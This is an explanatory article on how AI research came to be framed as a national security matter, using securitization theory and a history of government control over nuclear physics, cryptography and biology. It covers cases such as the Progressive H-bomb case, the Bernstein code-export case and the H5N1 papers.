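# AI research as a security threat and a matter for law enforcement: history, arguments and effects

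## What it means to treat a science as a security matter

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the work of designing, training and testing computer systems that do what otherwise takes human intelligence. Universities do much of it, but the most capable general-purpose models come from a few companies, known as frontier developers. For decades the field was subject to the ordinary controls of science, such as grant conditions and peer review. Governments have since come to regard it as a national security matter, as they did nuclear physics, cryptography and parts of biology after 1945. In 2026 investigators, prosecutors and courts in the United States turned their attention to the developers.

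Political scientists call it "securitization" when an issue moves out of ordinary politics and comes to be treated as a security matter that justifies exceptional measures, whether or not the danger is real. Securitization and policing often go together, but either can happen without the other.

### How an issue becomes a security matter

The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1980s and 1990s, many of their colleagues wanted to widen the study of security beyond armies to include poverty or the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver objected that the word "security" keeps its historical associations. Calling pollution a security problem evokes an attack and a defence, and gives the state the main role, which "is not always an improvement". He proposed studying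 the act of calling something a security problem. Some utterances are acts, such as making a promise or naming a ship, and he counted "security" among them. An official who uses the word takes a development out of ordinary political debate and claims a special right to stop it.

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes. The theory has five parts. For example, a minister might tell parliament that a published method for altering a virus could kill millions, and ask for the power to censor journals. The minister is the securitizing actor, usually someone whose position lends weight to the claim. The population is the referent object, the thing under threat that has "a legitimate claim to survival". The virus in hostile hands is the existential threat.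 Parliament is the audience, which may accept or reject the claim. Censorship is the extraordinary measure, a step normal rules would not allow.

Until parliament agrees, the minister has made only a securitizing move. Parliament's acceptance turns the move into a securitization, and that acceptance depends on persuasion, not on the facts about the virus. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet most societies handle road deaths through ordinary regulation and treat terrorism as grounds for surveillance and war. Even a trivial danger can be used to justify emergency powers, so the theory can't be used to test whether AI is dangerous. It helps explain what officials gain by calling AI dangerous, since, as Wæver argued, power holders can always try to securitize an issue to control it.

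Scholars disagree about how exceptional a measure must be to count as securitization. Floyd, a security theorist, describes the Copenhagen picture as one in which the executive decides both that an emergency exists and what to do about it, an idea that goes back to the German jurist Carl Schmitt. She adds that few securitizations today look like that. A looser definition, which Buzan and Wæver gave in 2003 and Stritzel (2007) quotes, requires only that the shared belief in a threat "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". If only rule-breaking by the executive counts, a government that acts on AI through statutes and court orders has securitized very little, even if its language is alarmed, but it may have securitized a good deal under the looser definition.

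### Threat, risk and normal politics

Security language comes in two main kinds. Threat-based framing describes a named adversary and imminent harm, as in "A rival state is stealing our models," and it justifies urgent or exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based framing describes possible future harm with diffuse causes, as in "Models may become good enough at chemistry to help a poisoner," and it justifies precaution and ordinary regulation. In normal politics, officials weigh a technology's benefits against other goods, such as productivity against jobs, and settle on a compromise without appealing to survival.

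*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) distinguishes threats from risks by how they relate to harm. A threat implies a direct chain from a source to a harm, while a risk concerns the conditions that make some later harm possible. Hobson and Corry doubt that treating something as a risk always leads to milder policy. A threat ends when the enemy gives up, but the conditions for future harm never quite go away, so measures against them can spread without a natural stopping point. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 argument about technologies that could let small groups destroy civilization. They read it as leading to worldwide surveillance and pre-emptive policing.

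Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, take the opposite view. They grant that risk talk can make insecurity feel permanent, but they prefer it to threat talk because its usual remedies, such as monitoring and reporting, fit within existing regulation and leave room for agreements between states. The two positions are compatible if we compare remedies rather than vocabulary. Risk language is close to normal politics when it supports a reporting duty, but far from it when it supports a demand for total surveillance.

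### When humanity is the thing to protect

Most securitization concerns states. Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) says this is because states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, whereas someone who speaks for the whole world has trouble finding an audience. Securitization attempted at that larger scale is called macrosecuritization. Its referent object, the thing to be protected, may be humanity, and one overarching danger organizes many smaller security concerns.

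People have made both kinds of claim about AI, and the two can conflict. A government that fears a rival's AI has reason to build its own faster and put it to military use, while one that fears AI itself has reason to slow down together with its rival. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, blamed great-power rivalry for states' repeated failure to act against dangers to humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that, in an extreme case, a state might bomb another's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

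The two aims need not conflict, because a measure taken for national security can also protect humanity as a whole. A government might order companies to guard their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run or alter a trained model, in order to keep them from China. That would also make the weights harder for terrorists to obtain. Similarly, if a country protects itself by making developers limit what their models can do in biology, other countries benefit too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest and negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention afterwards. In their account, the outcome depends less on whether a speaker invokes the nation or humanity than on which danger the speaker names and what measure follows.

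Hobson and Corry make a more basic objection, that someone has to define "humanity" and choose the means of saving it, and in practice this will be a powerful state or a security elite. They note that conquerors have often acted in the name of civilization. Their objection is a reason to ask who would hold the emergency powers and who could take them away, though it does not show that a danger to everyone is unreal.

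### What twenty-five American texts contain

To see which of these framings Americans used for AI, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells gathered 25 "speech acts" from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the press. They drew up a list of codes from securitization theory, revised it to 30 after a first reading, and marked each passage where a code applied. They applied "security" 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "control" 659, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. They also counted how often pairs of codes occurred together.

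| Code | Together with "risk" | Together with "threat" | Together with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

In this corpus, "regulation" appears with "risk" about nine times as often as with "threat". "Risk" is three times as common as "threat", so after adjusting for word frequency, "regulation" is roughly three times as likely to appear with "risk". After the same adjustment, military language appears about as often with "threat" as with "risk", but well over twice as often with "adversary".

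Government bodies with different mandates framed AI differently. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise it and the president. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all codings in that report and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, "militarization" made up 1.60 per cent and "regulation" 20.32 per cent. The party in power might explain some of the difference, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call that evidence inconclusive. Two of the 25 texts, one of them a 2024 State Department statement, contained no security framing.

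Technical bodies mostly spoke on behalf of humanity rather than any one country. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, issued statements about catastrophic risks to humanity and called for international governance. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement in 2023 that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2024 of a contest between the "free world" and China.

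The corpus is small and the researchers chose it by hand. They searched for government documents that discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats, so "security" ranks first among the codes partly because of how they searched. Long reports contribute far more codings than one-sentence statements. The framing labels also rest on judgement as much as on counting. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class the Center for AI Safety's sentence as threat-based because it invokes extinction and nuclear war, although its operative word is "risk". Both worked for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded the research and has a stake in how governments approach such risks. The study is good evidence that several framings coexisted in official and expert language up to 2024, but it cannot show how common each was and does not measure whether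 any audience was persuaded.

### One text through the five parts

Biden's order shows that a real case may not fit the theory neatly. The securitizing actor is the president, and the referent object is in the text, which lists biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among "other national security dangers". The existential threat is harder to identify. "Risk" accounts for 42.24 per cent of the order's codings, but the order does not centre on an enemy, and nothing in the passages that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote suggests that the nation might perish.

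As for extraordinary measures, the order required developers of models above a certain size to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells don't consider this exceptional, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face similar duties. They think a compulsory government register of every powerful AI system would probably require securitization first. But they leave out the legal basis for the reporting duty, which was exceptional even though the reporting itself was ordinary. Biden imposed the duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

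The last element is acceptance by an audience. Biden did not have to persuade Congress, because an executive order needs no vote there, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order was a securitizing move that used the language of risk, relied on mostly routine measures, and never gained settled acceptance.

### From security to policing

A government can treat a science as vital to security without policing anyone, for example by funding more of it or recruiting the scientists. A prosecutor can also charge a researcher with grant fraud without claiming that national survival is at stake. Policing of research means control through investigation, compulsion and punishment, as opposed to funding rules, professional norms or voluntary commitments. Governments have five main legal instruments for controlling research, and the evidence needed to use each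 one differs a great deal. In the United States, the requirements are broadly as follows.

| Instrument | Who wields it | What the law demands first |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The president and officials with authority to classify | An official's judgement that disclosure could damage national security |
| Export control | Mainly the Commerce Department, and the State Department for arms | That the item falls under a control list or rule; the exporter need not be under suspicion |
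| Licensing | A regulator with powers from a statute, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors | That the applicant prove it meets the conditions |
| Civil enforcement | Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, and state attorneys general | For documents, relevance to a lawful inquiry; for a judgment, usually that a violation is more likely than not |
| Criminal law | Federal and state prosecutors | For an arrest or a search warrant, probable cause; for a conviction, proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including knowledge or intent |

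Secrecy normally covers information that the government owns or controls, so most private research falls outside it. Nuclear weapons data and certain patent applications are the chief exceptions. Under prepublication review, an authority examines a paper before it may be published. Export control law requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. It can apply to a conversation with a foreign colleague inside an American laboratory, though published work and much basic research are exempt. Licensing goes further because it forbids an activity until an authority permits it. A state attorney general, the chief legal officer of a US state, can investigate and sue companies under state law without waiting for the federal government to act.

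Security claims have the most influence on legal decisions that require the least proof. An official can classify a document because they expect its release to cause harm, and courts rarely question that judgment. In a criminal trial, the same prediction does not by itself prove guilt, because the jury must find that a particular person did something a statute already prohibited. Security claims still affect earlier decisions, when legislators write the statutes and investigators choose whom to investigate.

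Policing can also target three different parties. The first is the foreign thief or spy who takes model weights or trade secrets from a laboratory, in which case the developer is the victim. The second is the person who misuses AI, for instance to break into a bank's network, in which case the developer is a supplier and perhaps a witness. The third is the developer itself, for example if it misleads the public about its safety tests or if its own system causes the damage.

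Threat-based framing suits the pursuit of thieves and spies, because it involves an adversary and a laboratory to defend as a national asset. Risk-based framing more readily leads to scrutiny of the developer, whose choices create the conditions for later harm. A company can be in both positions at once, asking the government to guard its model weights while another government office demands its internal records. If the company releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, theft of those weights is no longer a concern, and attention shifts to the people who misuse the model and the company that released it.

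## 1945 to 2012: how nuclear physics, cryptography and biology were policed

Before AI, the United States government tried to control three sciences whose results an enemy could use against the country. It relied on secrecy and state ownership in nuclear physics. In cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, it used export law, patents and persuasion. Biologists wrote their own rules in the 1970s, and criminal investigators became involved after 2001.

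### Nuclear physics: ideas that are secret from birth

American physicists began to censor themselves before any law required it. After chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, Leo Szilard, then at Columbia University, urged colleagues to withhold work that might help Nazi Germany build a bomb. Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that Szilard's first attempts failed, but by June 1940 a committee of scientists was reviewing papers on fission before publication. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had rejected graphite because of a mistaken measurement, and they never obtained enough of the alternative, heavy water, for key experiments.

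By 1945 the U.S. government knew how to build an atomic bomb and feared that the secret would get out. The first draft of what became the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* would have left basic research free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators struggled to draw a line between the two. In early 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The act that Congress passed gave a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb.

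The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material for power. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison. A jury could recommend death for someone who meant to injure the United States. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to report on a person's "character, associations, and loyalty" before that person could see restricted data.

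Lawyers call the resulting doctrine "born secret" or "born classified". Most government information is open until an official classifies it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who had the idea or paid for the work. Under the 1946 Act, the commission could only choose whether to release it. A private physicist without a security clearance could work out something about bomb design and then commit a crime by telling a colleague. Quist points out that the physicist might even lose the right to possess the result. The doctrine rests on the assumption that a new discovery could be too dangerous to leave open while officials decide whether to classify it.

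Congress loosened the system in 1954, when industry wanted to build power reactors. The 1946 Act had allowed the commission to release data only if publication would not harm national security. The new Act allowed release as long as it posed no "undue" risk. From 1955 companies could obtain permits to use restricted data, though new ideas covered by the Act were still secret from the moment someone had them.

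The commission usually enforced the doctrine by asking private parties to comply. In 1950, at its request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies gave up research on gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium, after a similar request.

### The Progressive case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. The department, which had inherited the commission's powers over information, replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and the government sued on 8 March. It did not claim that the writer, Howard Morland, had seen classified documents.

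The government wanted a temporary order, so it had to show only that it would probably win at trial and that publication before then would do irreparable harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the district judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement and that some of Morland's facts were public. But the article also contained concepts he could not find elsewhere, and he thought they might let a medium-sized country skip years of failed attempts. Bethe supported the government in a sworn statement. About twenty-six years after the first American test, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb.

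Warren then reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He based his decision on this "disparity of risk" and on the Atomic Energy Act. No similar law had applied in the Pentagon Papers case, when the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren proposed mediation, but the magazine's lawyer told him that press freedom was not negotiable, as The Press reported in *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979). Warren then issued an order barring publication, which he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

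Warren's comparison depends far more on how bad each mistake would be than on how likely it is. If judges applied it generally, a government could suppress almost any technical publication by describing a large enough disaster. Warren limited this danger by requiring evidence about this particular article, but he had to choose between experts who flatly disagreed.

The order failed within six months. In September, another publisher printed essentially the same information, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October without ruling on the merits (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says that Warren's opinion still serves as precedent. But a district court's ruling does not bind other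 courts, and the appeals court never decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's ideas secret from the moment they exist.

The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress that the law had worked, since a court had enforced it. In hearings for the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the department really relied on the threat of the law, which might fail if anyone tested it. The department's deputy general counsel replied that this "may very well be true", though he denied that it was a deliberate policy. The committee also asked why the government had sued to stop Morland's account, since the suit confirmed that the account was accurate.

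The doctrine still exists. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy declared privately developed information on enriching uranium with lasers to be restricted data, the first such decision under rules the department issued in 1998.

### Cryptography: a letter, a patent and a voluntary scheme

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the American government. Until the 1970s it had little competition at home. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the agency regarded the technique as classified but accepted that the two men had worked without access to secret material.

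The NSA had reason to worry that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or notice that their existing ones were weak. Researchers might also undermine American codes, which stayed in use for decades. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the agency was then working on equipment meant to last through 2030, while some machines in service dated from shortly after the Second World War.

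Congress had never passed a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, so pressure on researchers came through laws written for other purposes. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium with papers by Hellman and his students. Meyer warned that publishing such work could break the law on arms exports, which treated military cryptography as a munition. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

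Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was probably legal and that the university would defend him, but that it could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, since Stanford might have trouble justifying their legal costs and a long case could harm a young researcher more than a tenured professor. In October 1977 the two students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

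In the same month the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If he told anyone except federal agents how the device worked, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason, no end date and no route of appeal. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests in the press, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

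Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in July 1977, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature. He had approved the scrambler order after his reviewers disagreed, on the principle that doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. The House Committee on Government Operations found that the law made such errors easy. A defence agency only had to be of the opinion that disclosure would harm national security, and the Patent Office then had to issue the order. The main military patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders in forty years, and no court had reviewed whether any of them was appropriate.

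Inman argued for more control in a public speech in January 1979. He said that the NSA still broke some foreign codes, and that if American scholars discovered and published the same methods, the targets would improve their codes. He also warned that scholars might rediscover the principles behind American devices and make those devices useless. He did not want to stop outside research, but he acknowledged that he knew of no legal limit on publishing it inside the United States, and he saw the lack of a limit as the problem. He could not give details without exposing secrets, so outsiders could not check how serious the danger was.

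Hellman thought Inman was overlooking the danger to businesses and private citizens, who were starting to depend on computers and would be open to theft and surveillance without good codes. He called this "an internal national security threat". He thought secrecy might protect the NSA's work but still leave the country less secure.

Inman first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no support in Congress or in President Jimmy Carter's administration. The NSA had more influence over grants. It already commented on cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, the government's main funder of basic research outside medicine. In 1980 the agency objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of the RSA code that later secured much internet traffic, and offered to pay for Adleman's work itself. Adleman refused because he feared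 the agency would classify his results. The foundation funded him, but required him to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to that requirement's wording and negotiated different wording for him.

Meanwhile, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory prepublication review and rejected it, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency could suggest changes or delays, and an author who disagreed could go to a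 five-member committee, but nobody had to submit a paper or follow the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge about real systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised security concerns about two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. Voluntary review had worked well, but under unusually favourable conditions. Wallerstein notes that the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA understood the work. The agency still worried that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through. The scheme lasted about a decade. Inman later recalled that it collapsed when uses for cryptography multiplied.

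### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

Officials also worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a great deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open scientific communication had contributed little. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the panel concluded that "security through secrecy" would chill research and eventually weaken American technology.

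President Ronald Reagan largely adopted that view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If federally funded work of this kind needs control, the funding agency is to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report the work if it is unclassified, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

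That exception left the export control statutes in force. The directive did not protect proprietary research or industrial development, whose results companies usually keep to themselves. *Physics Today* welcomed the policy in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, but another journal article, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, left a loophole. The directive gave universities a strong presumption of openness but did not give individual scientists a constitutional right to publish.

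### Zimmermann, Bernstein and the export of code

After losing the argument over papers, the government could still restrict the export of working software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy, a free program that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a licence. He faced possible prison and large legal bills, and supporters raised money for his defence. In 1995 MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him and gave no public explanation.

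Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code along with a paper about it. The State Department told him that he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the licensing rule was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. A district judge agreed with him.

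A Ninth Circuit appeals panel upheld that ruling two to one in May 1999, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the rules violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, set no time limit once an application reached the president, and offered no meaningful judicial review.

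The holding was narrow. The panel did not say that all software is speech or rule out a licensing system with better safeguards, and it left aside object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, and lawyers could no longer cite it as precedent. In January 2000, before those judges ruled, the government relaxed its export rules, which made publicly available source code much easier to post online. A district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

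In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set a precedent that still stands. It held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts may consider what code does as well as what it expresses. A government therefore has an easier case when it regulates a program for its effects than when it tries to suppress an idea.

### Biology: from Asilomar to the criminal courts

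In the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists told Warren that recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, might one day produce means of destruction that nobody should publish. Biologists had already begun to address the technique's risks themselves, though they were mainly concerned about laboratory accidents. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most work, with stricter safety measures for more dangerous experiments.

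The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories that broke them could lose their grants, but private companies were mostly free to ignore them. Asilomar's organizers had chosen to leave biological weapons off the agenda. The conference therefore offers evidence that scientists can agree on precautions against accidents, but much less evidence about whether they can stop deliberate misuse.

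Security became the main concern after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001. Congress barred several categories of people from possessing listed pathogens, and in 2002 it required laboratories holding those pathogens to register. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to search for them. Butler then signed a statement, which he later withdrew, saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Prosecutors charged him with lying to the FBI and later added charges related to smuggling, shipping, taxes and research contracts.

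A jury acquitted Butler of lying about the vials and of smuggling, but convicted him on 47 of 69 counts. Forty-four concerned money, chiefly payments from drug companies that prosecutors said he had concealed from his university. The other three concerned a parcel of plague bacteria that he had sent to Tanzania without the required licence and with a misleading label. He received two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2005. His defenders believed he was punished for causing a scare, though prosecutors could reply that a jury had found real offences.

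The case against Steven Kurtz was much weaker. Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, he called the emergency services, and the police who responded noticed his laboratory equipment. The FBI searched his home, and a grand jury looked into possible violations of the biological weapons law. Prosecutors instead charged him with mail and wire fraud, because a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for him. In April 2008, almost four years after the investigation began, a judge dismissed the indictment because the facts it alleged did not amount to a crime.

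Neither Butler nor Kurtz published anything dangerous. Investigators arrived because they suspected bioterrorism, but prosecutors then relied heavily on general fraud law, and the cases came to be about contracts and invoices. Avoiding dangerous research is therefore not enough to protect a scientist from this kind of prosecution, because the charge may concern paperwork that nobody would otherwise have examined.

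### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread from person to person. *Science* and *Nature* were considering the teams' papers when the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them.

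In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work, but it had no power to compel them. Supporters of the advice argued that an accident or attack could start a pandemic. Opponents answered that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognize a dangerous strain in nature, and that many scientists already knew the results. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, but it ended up lasting about a year.

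The board's plan required a way to give the full details only to scientists who needed them, and the government had none ready. Under NSDD-189, the government was supposed to control fundamental research through classification, but it had not classified this work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and supported publishing them, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

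The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether export law can cover a scientific paper. In the United States, the lasting result was a March 2012 policy that required federal agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. This moved the decision earlier, so that an agency could change an experiment before it produced results that the government might want to suppress.

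### Why control held in some places

Nuclear physics, cryptography and biology differed in ways that affected how far the state could control them, and people on both sides of arguments about AI now cite these fields.

| | Nuclear physics | Cryptography | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the dangerous thing material or information? | Both, but a bomb needs scarce material | Information, which software turns into a working tool | Both; pathogens are material, but they reproduce |
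| How many people could do the work? | Few, and only with a large industry behind them | A few dozen researchers around 1980, then programmers everywhere | Many for routine work, far fewer for experiments like those on H5N1 |
| Was the state the main customer? | Yes, for weapons | Yes at first, until businesses needed codes | No, though it was a major funder |
| Did control hold? | Largely for material, only partly for information | Not for publication; export rules slowed use for years | Partly for listed pathogens, not for the H5N1 papers |

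The scarcity of nuclear material probably mattered most. To build a hydrogen bomb, a reader of Morland's article would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium and the industry to use it, so the government could fail to suppress the article and still control the weapon. A cryptographic program needed only a computer, so the government had no other way to control its use once copies had spread.

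The size of a field and the role of the state also affected how willing researchers were to cooperate. Szilard's colleagues and the early cryptographers could agree on restraint because there were few of them, and the NSA could read nearly every important paper. Once banks and software companies wanted strong codes, they opposed controls on cryptography. It isn't possible to say exactly how much scarce materials, few experts and state demand each contributed, because there are only three fields to compare and the nuclear case had all three factors.

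## 2000 to 2022: AI turns from a funded science into a security question

The US military funded AI research for most of the field's history, and almost nobody policed it. From the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), paid for laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, whose researchers published most of what they found. Officials controlled the field mainly by deciding what to fund. In the 1970s Congress told the Pentagon to fund only research with a military purpose, several projects disappointed, and DARPA cut its support. DARPA increased its funding again in 1983 with a ten-year programme, costing about a billion dollars, to develop self-driving vehicles and computer assistants for pilots. Export rules covered the fastest computers, but researchers didn't need a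 licence to publish a learning algorithm.

### Joy's call to give research up

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms) because their products might one day copy themselves. He thought defensive shields would come too late and might be as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. Joy (2000) saw one realistic alternative, "relinquishment", which meant halting the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

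Joy took his model from arms control. The United States had abandoned biological weapons on its own, because others could easily copy whatever it developed, and a treaty followed in 1972. To enforce similar limits on commercial technology, inspectors would have to check company laboratories and online activity on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if doing so seriously harmed them. Joy admitted that nuclear work had been easier to monitor, since bomb tests leave measurable radioactivity.

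Joy's example was weaker than he suggested. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret programme, and the treaty has no inspectors who could have uncovered it. The treaty's members were negotiating an inspection system when Joy wrote, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect company secrets.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had helped to alarm Joy, shared his fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on deadly expertise. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can reproduce in the natural environment, backed by regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. He would have left most research alone and watched for misuse, rather than have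 inspectors watch researchers as Joy proposed. The objection that bans drive work underground is strongest where the work needs little equipment. A hydrogen bomb needs a great deal, and no terrorist group has secretly built one. Joy expected no such bottleneck in the new fields, because they depend on ideas, which anyone can copy, rather than on mined materials such as uranium.

John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, thought Joy had overlooked how society restrains technology. In the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear plant in every home, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties stopped them. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) expected similar forces to restrain the new technologies. Several of those forces are the kind of control Joy wanted, so the disagreement was partly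 about whether they would appear without a campaign. They also wrote that computer scientists were about as far as ever from building a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, which was a fair description in 2000 but no longer true by 2022.

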